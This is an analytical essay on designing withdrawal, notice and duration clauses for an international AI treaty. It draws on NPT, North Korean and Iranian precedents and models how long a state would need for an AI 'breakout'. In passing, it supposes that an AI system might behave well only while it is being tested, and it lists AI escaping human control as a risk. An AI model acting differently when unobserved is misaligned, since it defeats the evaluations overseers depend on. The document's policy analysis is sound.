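North Korea's legal status under the NPT is still unsettled, but it has kept building nuclear weapons regardless. The argument over the missing days of notice matters less now that the three-month notice period has long passed. Some commentators treated the January 2003 statement as a new notice, which would have taken effect that April if the reasons were adequate. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Editorial Preface* (2026), the introduction to a collection of NPT documents, counts North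 Korea among the treaty's 191 parties but calls its withdrawal legally contested. Other parties do not recognise the withdrawal as valid, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*.

### Can a state save up its notice?

The NPT does not mention suspending a notice. The Vienna Convention allows a state to revoke a notice before it takes effect, but does not provide for counting the time already passed toward a later withdrawal. If North Korea's argument were correct, any state could give notice, suspend it on the last day, and for years afterward be able to leave overnight. The remaining parties would lose the warning that the notice period is supposed to give them.

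An AI treaty could be just as vulnerable. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, but its withdrawal article does not mention revocation or suspension. A government could suspend its notice after eleven months, wait until its engineers had made more progress, and then claim that only one month of the notice period remained.

Drafters could prevent this by adding one sentence, which would say that a notice lapses if the state revokes, suspends or postpones it, and that any later notice requires a new statement of reasons and a full new notice period.

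This rule could make a last-minute settlement harder. A government that had waited eleven months might prefer to leave if pausing for talks meant restarting the wait. Drafters could therefore allow one extension of perhaps 30 days, with the other parties' consent. The state would then have to leave or let the notice lapse. The treaty's limits and inspections would continue during the extension, but the departing state could also use the time to prepare to leave.

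### Attempts to strengthen the NPT's exit clause

After North Korea left the NPT, which its parties have never amended, several governments tried to make withdrawal harder without an amendment. In 2004 a panel of former leaders and officials appointed by the UN Secretary-General proposed that any notice of withdrawal should lead to an immediate check on whether the departing state had complied with the treaty, ordered by the Security Council if necessary.

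Governments brought further ideas to the 2005 NPT review conference, which is held every five years. The United States wanted the Council to meet promptly after any notice of withdrawal, to identify possible responses and open a dialogue with the departing state. The European Union wanted the parties to affirm that a withdrawal could threaten international peace, which is the UN Charter's condition for sanctions or force. Canada had proposed a standing bureau that could call an emergency meeting of the parties. Russia accepted that states should take more responsibility for a decision to leave, but wanted political measures that did not change the treaty's text.

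The conference ended without agreement on any of these proposals. Bunn and Timerbaev then suggested that the Security Council and the IAEA could issue their own statements on the consequences of withdrawal. The Council could do this without the consent of every NPT party, and before its members had to take sides over a particular country.

The Council did something similar in Resolution 1887, adopted unanimously on 24 September 2009. It undertook to address any notice of withdrawal from the NPT "without delay", including the state's reasons, and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. This is the closest the proposals have come to an automatic Council review. But the resolution sets no deadline for a decision and no penalty for leaving, and any permanent member can still veto a response. No state has given notice since, so the commitment is untested.

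### The 2026 review conference

The parties had another chance to address withdrawal at the review conference in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. The United Nations listed measures on withdrawal among the expected topics. *Addressing "Vienna issues"*, a working paper submitted in 2024 by the eleven states of the Vienna Group of Ten, dealt partly with discouraging withdrawal.

Like those in 2015 and 2022, the conference produced no final document. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, put forward four drafts, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that by the last day, the text no longer expressed concern about North Korea's nuclear programme or mentioned Iran's non-compliance.

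These cuts did not produce agreement. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) says that the United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected that sentence and objected to the removal of an earlier condemnation of US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Viet did not put the document to a decision, so the rules on withdrawal did not change.

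Review conferences decide by consensus, which in effect gives every party a veto, as MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026* explains. An emergency meeting under the same rule could be even easier to block than the Security Council, where only five states have a veto. A departing state remains a party during its notice period, so it could block a decision about its own exit.

### Iran's threats to leave

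In 2026, Iranian politicians have repeatedly threatened to leave the NPT. On 28 March, Malek Shariati, a member of parliament, said that lawmakers had submitted a fast-tracked bill to leave (Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026)). Parliament had not met since joint US and Israeli strikes on the country began. The Guardian Council, which reviews Iranian legislation, would also have to approve the bill (The Indian Express' *Iranian politicians push for nuclear treaty exit* (2026)).

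Iran's threats to withdraw continued in the autumn. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes, with Russia, China and Niger opposed, according to *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* from Al-Ahed News, an outlet linked to Hezbollah. Lawmakers announced a new withdrawal bill on 20 September, and nine days later parliament's deputy speaker said it would consider a proposal to leave (Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026)). On 15 November a senior member of parliament still called withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) from Press TV, which is Iranian state media. Iran had apparently not given notice by then.

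A threat to withdraw does not start the three-month notice period or require Iran to explain itself to the Security Council. Iran can use it to pressure other governments while remaining in the treaty. But the public debate gives those governments more warning than the treaty requires.

If Iran did give notice, it would have a stronger case than North Korea had. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* reports that Shariati quoted the treaty's supreme interests clause and that supporters of the bill cited the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and 2026. Attacks on nuclear facilities under international inspection are extraordinary events that clearly relate to the treaty's subject matter. Iran could plausibly meet even the stricter reading of the clause, although other parties might reply that its own violations caused the crisis.

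The Council would then have to consider a withdrawal for which American air strikes were a main reason, and the United States could veto any response it disliked. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions or force. Russia and China could also veto action against Iran, and their votes at the IAEA suggest they might.

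As the IAEA's decision shows, a treaty body that decides by majority can also refer a state to the Council for breaking the rules before that state announces its withdrawal. But the treaty body still needs the support of the Council's permanent members for the Council to impose a penalty.

### The veto problem in an AI treaty

The United States and China would probably be the main parties to an AI treaty, and each has a veto in the Security Council. If either withdrew from the treaty, it could block sanctions against itself. The Council could still discuss the withdrawal, which might embarrass the departing government but would probably not stop it.

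The Council could do more if a state other than the United States or China left. With American and Chinese support, it could require all UN members, including those that had never joined the AI treaty, to stop selling chips to that state. The treaty's parties could not impose such a duty on non-parties alone. But Russia, Britain or France could veto the measure, and the United States or China might protect an ally, as China did with North Korea.

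The permanent members could reduce this problem by agreeing on penalties in advance. They did so for Iran in Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal. Under that resolution, UN sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not prevent their return. Britain, France and Germany started this process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, although Russia and China disputed the legality of this. The United States and China might accept a similar arrangement for other countries leaving an AI treaty, but they would be much less likely to accept one for themselves.

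The MIRI draft requires a departing state to notify only the treaty's technical body, not the Security Council. That body would coordinate inspections and other monitoring. The withdrawal article uses the supreme interests wording but does not require the state to say which events jeopardized those interests, so the other parties might not know what would persuade it to stay.

The draft does allow parties to involve the Security Council later. Outside emergencies, they would normally try steps such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council before using force or sabotage to stop the development of superintelligence. The commentary by Scher and colleagues adds that the treaty's Executive Council could refer its recommendations to the Security Council. But the Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China, so neither could outvote the other. If one of them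 left the treaty, it would have almost the same problem as the Security Council.

### Who else should receive the notice?

Drafters could also have the notice go directly to every party, or require a conference soon after it arrives. The table compares these options with notifying either of the two councils.

| Recipient or forum | If the United States or China leaves | If another state leaves |
|---|---|---|
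| UN Security Council | The departing state can veto action | It can bind all UN members if no permanent member vetoes |
| Executive Council of the United States and China | Probably deadlocked | It can act quickly if both agree |
| Conference of the parties | The others can plan a joint response if the departing state has no vote | The same, but the United States and China can add their support |
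| Every party directly | Each can begin preparing at once | Each can begin preparing at once |

Direct notice is the simplest option and the only one that requires no decision by anyone else. The MIRI draft's withdrawal article does not specify how soon the technical body must inform the parties. A week's delay would matter little in a twelve-month notice period, but more in one of three or four months. The parties might also disagree about when the period began if the technical body questioned whether the notice was valid. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the CTBT, notice also goes directly to every party, so neither treaty relies on a single recipient.

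Wider notice could make a private dispute public. Other governments and companies might then start buying chips, and the departing government could find it more embarrassing to change its mind. But a withdrawal by a major AI power would be hard to keep secret for long, and the other parties need the information to prepare. The departing government could give the other parties classified evidence separately and send the Security Council a shorter statement.

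A conference gives the parties a chance to coordinate those preparations. It might not persuade a major power to stay, just as the 2020 Open Skies conference did not, but countries that make chips or chipmaking equipment could use it to agree to limit supplies to that power.

The conference would have to happen sooner than under Open Skies or the CFE treaty. Even the CFE treaty's 21 days would use up about a sixth of a four-month notice period. The MIRI draft already requires a state accused of breaking the rules to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. A conference within a week of a withdrawal notice would fit that timetable, particularly if delegates could attend by secure video link.

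The voting rule would matter as much as the date. If the conference had to decide by consensus, the departing state could block any joint response. Drafters could let that state explain its reasons but not vote, and let the remaining parties decide by majority. Smaller parties might object to a majority imposing costly export controls on them, so the treaty could require some measures in advance and let the conference decide only when to begin them. If a treaty had only two parties, the one left after a withdrawal would have no one to confer with, and notifying the Security Council would mainly warn the rest of the world.

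## Should an AI treaty expire, be renewed or last indefinitely?

A withdrawal clause matters less in a treaty that will soon end anyway, so drafters also have to decide how long an AI treaty should last. Negotiators of earlier agreements handled duration in several ways, which differ mainly in what happens if the parties can't agree on anything further.

### Four agreements and their end dates

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, had a ten-year term that the two countries could extend by up to five years. They signed it in 2010, and it took effect in February 2011. In early 2021, shortly before it was due to end, they agreed to extend it by the full five years. *The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (Budlong, 2021) predicted that they would then have to negotiate a new treaty that took account of newer technology. But relations worsened, Russia suspended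 its participation in 2023, and no successor was ready when New START expired in February 2026.

An expiry date can interrupt cooperation even when both governments want it to continue. START I expired in December 2009, while the United States and Russia were still negotiating New START. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's book on treaty design, points out that the United States could not inspect Russian nuclear forces on site for more than a year. This did little harm because nuclear arsenals change slowly. A year without inspectors in data centres would be more dangerous, because a state could complete a large training run in that time.

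The NPT had a fixed term followed by a decision on its future. The United States and the Soviet Union had first proposed a treaty that would last indefinitely. Italy, West Germany and Switzerland objected, and the Swiss government argued that nuclear science was developing too quickly and unpredictably for such a commitment. In October 1967 Italy suggested a fixed term that would renew automatically for every government that had not given six months' notice. The compromise of January 1968 was to hold a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect, where a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

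Graham argued in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* (1989) that the parties could not end the treaty at the 1995 conference and could at most choose a last fixed period. He also argued that if they boycotted the conference or reached no decision, the treaty would continue until a majority agreed otherwise. The treaty's text does not say this. Graham inferred it from the negotiations, in which Egypt, for example, accepted the clause only if it could not be used to end the treaty after 25 years. As general counsel of the US arms control agency, he was also defending a treaty his government wanted to keep, at a time when India and Nigeria were telling the United Nations that it would expire in 1995. The parties never had to settle the question, because in May 1995 they extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote.

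The approaching decision gave states without nuclear weapons some bargaining power. Nigeria warned in 1988 that these states might have no incentive to support an extension unless the nuclear powers made a legally binding promise not to use nuclear weapons against them. Graham replied that the conference could not attach new conditions without amending the treaty. In 1995 the parties avoided this obstacle by adopting separate political commitments, including some on disarmament, alongside the extension. Once the treaty was permanent, these states could no longer withhold an extension.

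The Washington Naval Treaty had a minimum term, after which one party's notice could end it for everyone. The treaty allowed Japan only about three-fifths as much battleship tonnage as Britain or the United States. Japan gave the required two years' notice in late December 1934, which ended the limits on the first possible date, 31 December 1936. Britain, France and the United States signed a looser replacement in March 1936 without Japan.

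Under this design, one party's withdrawal also frees the remaining parties from their promises to each other, which is a drawback. If any of thirty parties could end an AI treaty by leaving, a country with few chips could release the United States and China from their limits. Drafters who copied the naval treaty would probably want to give this power only to the few states whose restraint is essential to the others.

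The nuclear deal that Iran reached with six other governments in 2015 had different end dates for different limits. For ten years, it capped the number of centrifuges Iran could use to enrich uranium, and for fifteen, it capped the enrichment level and the size of the stockpile. Inspectors could monitor centrifuge production for twenty years and the supply of uranium ore concentrate for twenty-five. American critics complained that the deal only postponed an Iranian bomb, and President Trump cited the expiry dates when he took the United States out of it in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year, so no one learned how governments would have reacted if the main limits had lapsed on schedule.

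The order of those dates would still be useful in an AI treaty. If inspections and the chip register continued for some years after the compute cap lapsed, each party could see what the others were building and might feel less need to assume the worst.

### Why do so many treaties have an end date?

An AI treaty with an end date would not be unusual. In Koremenos's random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, the typical agreement has a finite duration. *(Re)discovering the continent* reports that over 80 per cent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones have finite durations.

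Koremenos attributes finite treaty terms to uncertainty. Later events can change who gains from an agreement and by how much, and in some fields governments can learn how an agreement works only by trying it. A state that fears being stuck with a bad bargain may refuse to sign a permanent treaty but accept one that lasts five years, after which it can ask to renegotiate. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) therefore predicts that states will choose finite terms more often when uncertainty is greater and when they are more averse to risk, and less often when such terms are burdensome.

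*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) illustrates the argument with the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to raise and stabilise prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted shares that could change. A limited term allowed both groups to sign. Although each agreement was short, the cooperation lasted for decades, with new agreements in 1968, 1976 and 1983 that changed the quotas. By 1983, Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent.

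The figures by field roughly fit this explanation. A working paper, *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2009), uses an earlier version of the sample with 145 agreements. Coders judged that uncertainty about future conditions was a significant problem in 80 per cent of the economic agreements, 68 per cent of the security agreements, 48 per cent of the environmental agreements and 43 per cent of the human rights agreements. Economic agreements thus had both more uncertainty and more end dates than environmental ones. Uncertainty is probably not the whole explanation, since *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that existing laws and institutions also strongly influence the choice.

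However, eleven of the fifteen weapons treaties compared earlier have no end date. The sample is a poor guide to weapons treaties because many of its security agreements carried out a 1951 American law on foreign aid. Graham suggests another reason for the difference, which is that states could accept arms control treaties with no end date partly because a supreme interests clause let them leave if circumstances changed. On this view, a withdrawal clause partly serves the purpose of an end date. Koremenos regards the two as solutions to different problems, and the distinction seems important for AI. A withdrawal clause helps one state that can no longer accept the treaty, while an end date makes all the parties reconsider terms that may have stopped working for any of them.

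The coffee example is also an imperfect model for AI. If talks on new quotas had failed, exporters would have faced unstable prices until they reached another agreement, whereas a state could use a gap between compute caps to train a system that no later agreement could undo.

### Two plans for AI

Finke recommends an agreement that ends after five years. During that time, the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would decide whether to accept them, since Finke fears that an organisation acting alone might make them too lax or too strict. If the parties could not agree by the end of the fifth year, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

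Finke models the proposal on the 1985 ozone convention, whose parties first committed themselves to research and left binding limits for later, but reverses the order. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning, the limits would apply from the start and the parties would decide later how to lift them.

The MIRI draft would last indefinitely, with a review every three years. Scher and colleagues expect that making superintelligence safe could take decades, so they see no reason to set an end date. The parties could change the training limits after the treaty took effect, and the treaty's technical body could revise other details, such as how many chips a group may keep outside monitored facilities.

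Finke compared seven ways of deciding when to relax an agreement. The criteria included accuracy (how well a condition reflects whether the risks have been dealt with), verifiability (how clearly the parties can tell that the condition has been met), sovereignty (how much freedom states keep) and precedent (whether similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements).

| Basis for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
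|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

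These ratings are Finke's judgement and are not based on a survey or measurement. They are also not entirely consistent, since Finke rates precedent for treaties with no condition as low in the discussion but medium in the table.

Finke considers accuracy the most important criterion, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. By that ranking, progress in safety is the most attractive basis for relaxing the limits, but researchers do not agree on how to measure it. One possible test is to pay skilled attackers to spend a fixed amount of time trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. Passing would be only weak evidence that the system won't cause mass unemployment, or that it will behave well when it isn't being tested. Finke doesn't endorse any particular test, and the five-year term is mainly a way to allow time to develop one.

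### Preparing for a known end date

The obvious objection to a fixed term is that everyone knows when it will end. Finke acknowledges that AI developers who expect no renewal would spend the last part of the term getting ready to expand. Graham similarly argued that if the NPT's parties had faced a definite end date, each would have felt pressure to be able to acquire nuclear weapons immediately afterwards, if only because the others might.

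Under a five-year compute cap, a developer could lawfully buy chips, build data centres and plan a training run for the first day of the sixth year. The timing of these preparations would depend on how long the assets last. According to Scher and colleagues, AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, so chips bought in the first year would be ageing by the fifth. A chip factory would be a better early investment because it could still make new chips when the treaty ended. Inspectors might therefore see factories built first and a rush of chip purchases near the end.

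A pause can become less stable even if nobody stockpiles with the end date in mind. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a plan in which the United States and China would stop advancing frontier AI in 2035 and resume in 2040. Because the supply of computing power would keep growing during the pause, a secret project would need less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. For example, if the computing power a state could use doubled every year, a training run that would have taken a year at the start of the pause would take about eleven days at the end.

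This problem affects a treaty of any length, but it is worse in a longer one unless the parties also limit chips. The MIRI draft would let its Executive Council cap annual chip production, allowing enough to replace old chips and expand modestly. Finke accepts that a fixed-term agreement might need extra measures of this kind, which would make it harder to enforce. These measures would also be harder to negotiate, because a government that expected to resume training in five years would have little reason to let its chip industry shrink in the meantime.

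The end date would also give companies a date to focus their lobbying on. An AI developer might accept a permanent limit and turn to other products. If the limit were up for renewal in eighteen months, the developer would have a strong reason to keep its research teams together and campaign against renewal.

### A cap that outlasts its purpose

An indefinite treaty avoids the approach of an expiry date, but its numerical limits can become outdated. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to make models trained at their proposed cap more capable, possibly much more, even before such a treaty takes effect. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, a training run at the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would after five years achieve what had required 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. The treaty would then allow capabilities that the cap was meant to prevent.

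The draft's restrictions on research into better training methods would prevent this if they worked perfectly. But such research is hard to monitor, so the parties would probably have to lower the cap from time to time. Either the United States or China could block a reduction in the Executive Council.

An indefinite treaty could also keep the cap in place even if powerful AI could be made safe. Either country might refuse to raise the cap because it expected to fall behind once training resumed, and it would face no deadline for changing its position.

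A review every three years would expose these disagreements but, like many of the NPT's reviews, might not resolve them. A review has more effect if failure to agree has a consequence. Drafters could, for example, have the cap fall automatically by a set proportion each year unless the parties agreed on another figure. A party that wanted looser limits would then have to negotiate, and delay would not preserve an outdated cap. However, drafters would have to set the proportion by guessing how algorithms will progress, and a bad guess could result in a ban on harmless systems.

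### A vote to continue or a vote to stop?

The table compares what would happen under each design if the parties failed to agree.

| Agreement or plan | If the parties agree on nothing | What one party can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| New START | It ends after its fixed term | Prevent an extension |
| NPT before 1995 | It continues, on Graham's reading | Leave under the supreme interests clause |
| Washington Naval Treaty | It continues after 1936 | End it for everyone with two years' notice |
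| 2015 Iran deal | Its limits lapse one after another | Begin the return of UN sanctions |
| Finke's plan | It ends after five years | Prevent an extension |
| MIRI draft | It continues indefinitely | Leave with twelve months' notice |

If an AI treaty continues only when every party votes to renew it, any party can end it for everyone at the end of the term by refusing, without showing that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Finke's withdrawal clause would be strict for five years and then irrelevant in practice. Finke suggests that the agreement of a smaller group of parties might be enough to move to the next phase. This would stop a minor party from blocking progress, but the United States and China would both insist on being in the group.

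If the treaty instead continues unless the parties vote to end it, a government that wants to leave has to persuade the others or use the withdrawal clause. The rule also affects bargaining power. When a treaty is about to lapse, the party that minds least can demand concessions for renewing it. The party happiest with the existing limits can resist changing them if the treaty continues by default.

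The better default depends on which mistake would be worse. Ending the limits too early could allow someone to build a system that nobody can control, and the parties could not reverse that by signing another treaty. Keeping the limits too long would delay medical and economic benefits, but the parties could still lift them later, and a state that could not accept the delay could withdraw. For governments that take the danger seriously enough to sign such a treaty, this favours a treaty that continues until the parties vote to end it. That default would also prevent a diplomatic quarrel over something else, like those that surrounded New START in its last years, from ending the treaty by accident.

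Koremenos's work suggests the main difficulty with this is that governments unsure about the danger may refuse to join a treaty that continues until others agree to end it. Italy's 1967 proposal offers a possible compromise. An AI treaty could run for five years at a time and renew automatically for every party that had not given notice before the term ended. A doubtful government would know when it could leave without claiming an emergency, and the treaty would continue for the others. The known date would still encourage some preparation, but less than if the limits ended for everyone on that date, because the remaining parties would still be bound by the treaty and could agree to deny chips to a state that left. If that state were the United States or China, the others might not stay in the treaty for long.

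## How does a notice period compare with the time an AI breakout takes?

A notice period of only three months does little harm if the departing state then needs years to build what the treaty forbade, but if it needs only weeks, the notice period is nearly all the warning the other parties get. How long it needs depends largely on whether it already has the necessary chips.

### What a breakout requires

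To train a forbidden system, a state needs advanced chips, a data centre with enough electricity, time for the training run and people who know how to design it.

Chips are probably the hardest of these to obtain from scratch. *AI breakout time*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, points out that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. ASML produces about 60 of these machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each. A state that could not buy chips abroad and had no chip industry would probably need many years to make its own.

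Construction times are better documented, because satellites can photograph the sites. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, combines satellite images with permits and company statements to measure how long the largest American data centres take to go from first construction to one gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear plant. The times range from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that five gigawatt-scale sites were due to open in 2026, and that the fastest, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had a target of twelve months. Some of these dates were forecasts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware.

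Most developers have to wait longer. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that building the shell of a data centre alone takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets, and that the average wait for power is four years. A government in a hurry could waive permits, divert electricity from other users, and start training before the site was finished. Epoch forecast that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site would be running in March 2026, eighteen months before the rest.

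The length of a training run depends on the number of chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training, and a large run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 1,000 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, and 100,000 would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the cap, in the same time. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft would allow outside monitored facilities, would take about five years to reach the cap. Developers also run experiments beforehand and refine the model afterwards, so a month is closer to a minimum than to a typical figure for a large cluster.

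Frontier development requires few people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to it. They cite David Luan, the head of an Amazon research lab, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget to develop a frontier model. A government could afford to keep such a group together during a treaty. If the group had dispersed, reassembling it might take longer than the training run, though this is hard to estimate without a precedent.

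Existing AI models also shorten a breakout, because they help researchers build better ones. *AI breakout time* argues that going from 80 to 100 per cent of the way to a dangerous capability would therefore be faster than going from 60 to 80 per cent. A treaty that froze AI just below the danger level would leave very little time to catch a violator.

### Leaving with the chips or starting without them

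The table compares a leading state that leaves with all its equipment and a latecomer that has to build a frontier programme.

| Part of breakout time | Leading state that keeps its chips | Latecomer |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Already has them | Depends on whether anyone will sell them |
| Data centre | Already running | About 4 months for the fastest site so far, 12 for the fastest planned gigawatt site, up to 3.6 years for others |
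| Training run | About a month for 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s | The same with as many chips, longer with fewer |
| Algorithms and staff | In place unless the teams have dispersed | Some months to a few years behind |

A leading state could skip the two slowest steps, so its breakout might take only a few months, mostly for experiments and training. A latecomer would probably need at least a year, unless it had already bought the chips or found a suitable building.

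These estimates describe how long a state would need to train a model of a given size. Nobody knows what size would produce superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the time needed to reach it from the current frontier is unclear. A state might exceed the cap within days of leaving and still need several years, or a new method, to build the system the treaty was meant to prevent. Drafters therefore have to choose whether to measure the time to the dangerous capability, which is the one that matters for safety, or the time to exceed the cap, which is much easier to estimate.

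### A simple model of warning time

The following model is original and deliberately simple, and does not come from any of the works discussed here. All its quantities are in months:

- N is the notice period.
- B is the departing state's breakout time.
- P is the part of B that the state completes during the notice period.
- R is the reaction time of the remaining parties.

If the departing state keeps its treaty duties until its notice expires, the time from notice to the forbidden capability is

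N + B − P.

This is the warning the other parties get. They are safe if it is at least R.

The preparation time (P) can't be longer than the notice period (N) or the breakout time (B). If the state prepares as much as possible, the warning time shrinks to N or B, whichever is longer. So if drafters can't restrict preparation, either the notice period or the breakout time must on its own be at least as long as the reaction time.

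Suppose a leading state's breakout time is four months and the other states need nine months to react, perhaps five to agree on a response and four to restart their own AI programmes. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Notice (N) | Breakout time (B) | Done during notice (P) | Warning | At least 9 months? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 | No |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | No |
| 12 | 4 | 0 | 16 | Yes |
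| 12 | 4 | 4 | 12 | Yes |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 12 | Yes |
| 12 | 4 | Cheats from the first day | 4 at most | No |

Three months' notice gives four to seven months of warning, which is too short even if the state makes no preparations. Twelve months' notice gives twelve to sixteen months, which is enough. Three months' notice can also be enough if the breakout itself takes a year.

P would rarely equal B, because the training run would still be illegal until the state left. But the state could lawfully do much of the other work before leaving, just as the Pentagon awarded contracts for its missile silos two months before the United States left the ABM Treaty. The state might even reduce B by adding chips. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Cottier (2026) found that the computing capacity of the largest single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it would more than triple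 during a twelve-month notice period. A long notice period therefore works best if the departing state is barred from expanding its data centres during that time.

The last row shows the main weakness of notice. A state that begins its breakout on the day it gives notice can finish in four months, whether the treaty requires three months' notice or twelve. If the other states discover the breakout after D months, they have only B − D months left to respond. With a breakout time of four months and a detection delay of two, that leaves two months. They would still know from the notice when to start looking, which they would not if the state cheated in secret.

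Hidden chips would make such cheating easier. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a US-China agreement called Plan A, under which auditors would track AI chips. The group estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. That would leave 15,000 unaccounted for in every million H100s. On the assumptions above, 15,000 H100s working together could reach the MIRI cap in about two days, or ten times the cap in just under three weeks. But their owners would have to bring them together and power them secretly, which is harder than hiding them in separate warehouses.

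Monitoring that discourages cheating might still give the other parties little warning. In the main example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower would be indifferent between cheating and complying if monitoring gave it about a 32 per cent chance of being caught within the twelve months it needed to catch up. At that rate, discovery would take about 31 months on average. If a government cheated anyway, the others would probably find out only after it had caught up. Drafters who rely on notice to protect the remaining parties therefore need inspections that can detect a violation within weeks.

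### When an outsider is catching up

A long notice period can also leave a state exposed to a rival outside the treaty. Let C be the longest time a state can safely stay bound while an outsider catches up. The notice period should be no longer than C.

Suppose that C is four months, that B and R are still four and nine, and that the departing state can complete its preparations during the notice period, so that P = B. No notice period would work, because the others would need at least nine months' notice and the departing state could safely accept no more than four. If C were twelve months instead, any notice period between nine and twelve months would satisfy both. The same clause could be reasonable or unworkable depending on how quickly an outsider could build.

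If C is only four months, the parties have to increase B or reduce R. With a breakout time of nine months, for example, the others would have enough warning even with a short notice period. But the departing state would then take longer to catch up with the outsider after leaving. Limits on chips would solve both problems only if they also slowed outsiders, for instance through export controls, because that would increase C. The parties could reduce R by agreeing in advance on how to respond if someone left, instead of starting negotiations on the day of the notice. They could also keep their own ability to restart development, although that would shorten each party's breakout time.

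C is not the same as how far behind the outsider is. Finke uses an estimate that the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones. If American developers stopped, Chinese developers might need more than seven months to draw level, because they would have no new American work to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* calls this copying diffusion and assumes that it closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. In a version of the model where the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, the time it needs to catch a halted leader is its initial lag multiplied by

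(1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u,

where u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If diffusion contributes four times as much as its own research, catching up takes about twice the lag. In the main example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months. But if it has as much computing power for research as the leader and doesn't depend on copying, it needs only 4.4 months.

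These are illustrative calculations, not estimates of what China or any other country could do, but they suggest that the source of a rival's progress matters as much as its distance from the frontier. A country that relies on published American research would be a less urgent threat during a pause than one with its own methods and plenty of chips.

### Four months or twelve?

Finke and the MIRI draft recommend very different notice periods, mainly because they address different dangers.

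Finke imagines a non-party that was far behind but has acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap, and is starting to build a data centre for them. Finke assumes the cap is roughly what a single American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. Finke takes two construction times from Epoch's data, twelve months for the fastest planned gigawatt site and about four months for the fastest frontier data centre completed so far, and recommends four months' notice based on the shorter one. A party that gave notice when the non-party started building could resume large training runs around the time the new data centre opened.

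This choice is cautious in some ways. The outsider would still have to complete a training run after finishing the building. The four-month site was probably xAI's Colossus 1, which the company said it built in 122 days inside an existing factory, so a government starting on empty land might need longer. But Finke's calculation leaves no time to discover the construction. A party that noticed it after two months and then gave notice would remain bound for two months after the outsider finished building.

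Finke also notes that construction could become faster, especially if the cap were low enough for a small data centre to reach it. The recommendation assumes that the parties cannot reliably prevent or predict an increase in a non-party's computing capacity. If they could track its chip purchases, they might learn of the threat well before construction began and could accept a longer notice period.

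Scher and colleagues chose the twelve-month notice period in the MIRI draft to allow ample time for checks that the departing state could not build dangerous AI after it left. They did not base it on an estimate of construction times. They also wanted to make leaving difficult, because they feared that if one country left to race towards superintelligence, others might follow. Their draft would require the state to remove or disable its large chip clusters during the notice period, so a leading state that complied would leave as a latecomer. If it then needed at least a year to rebuild, the others would have at least two years' warning.

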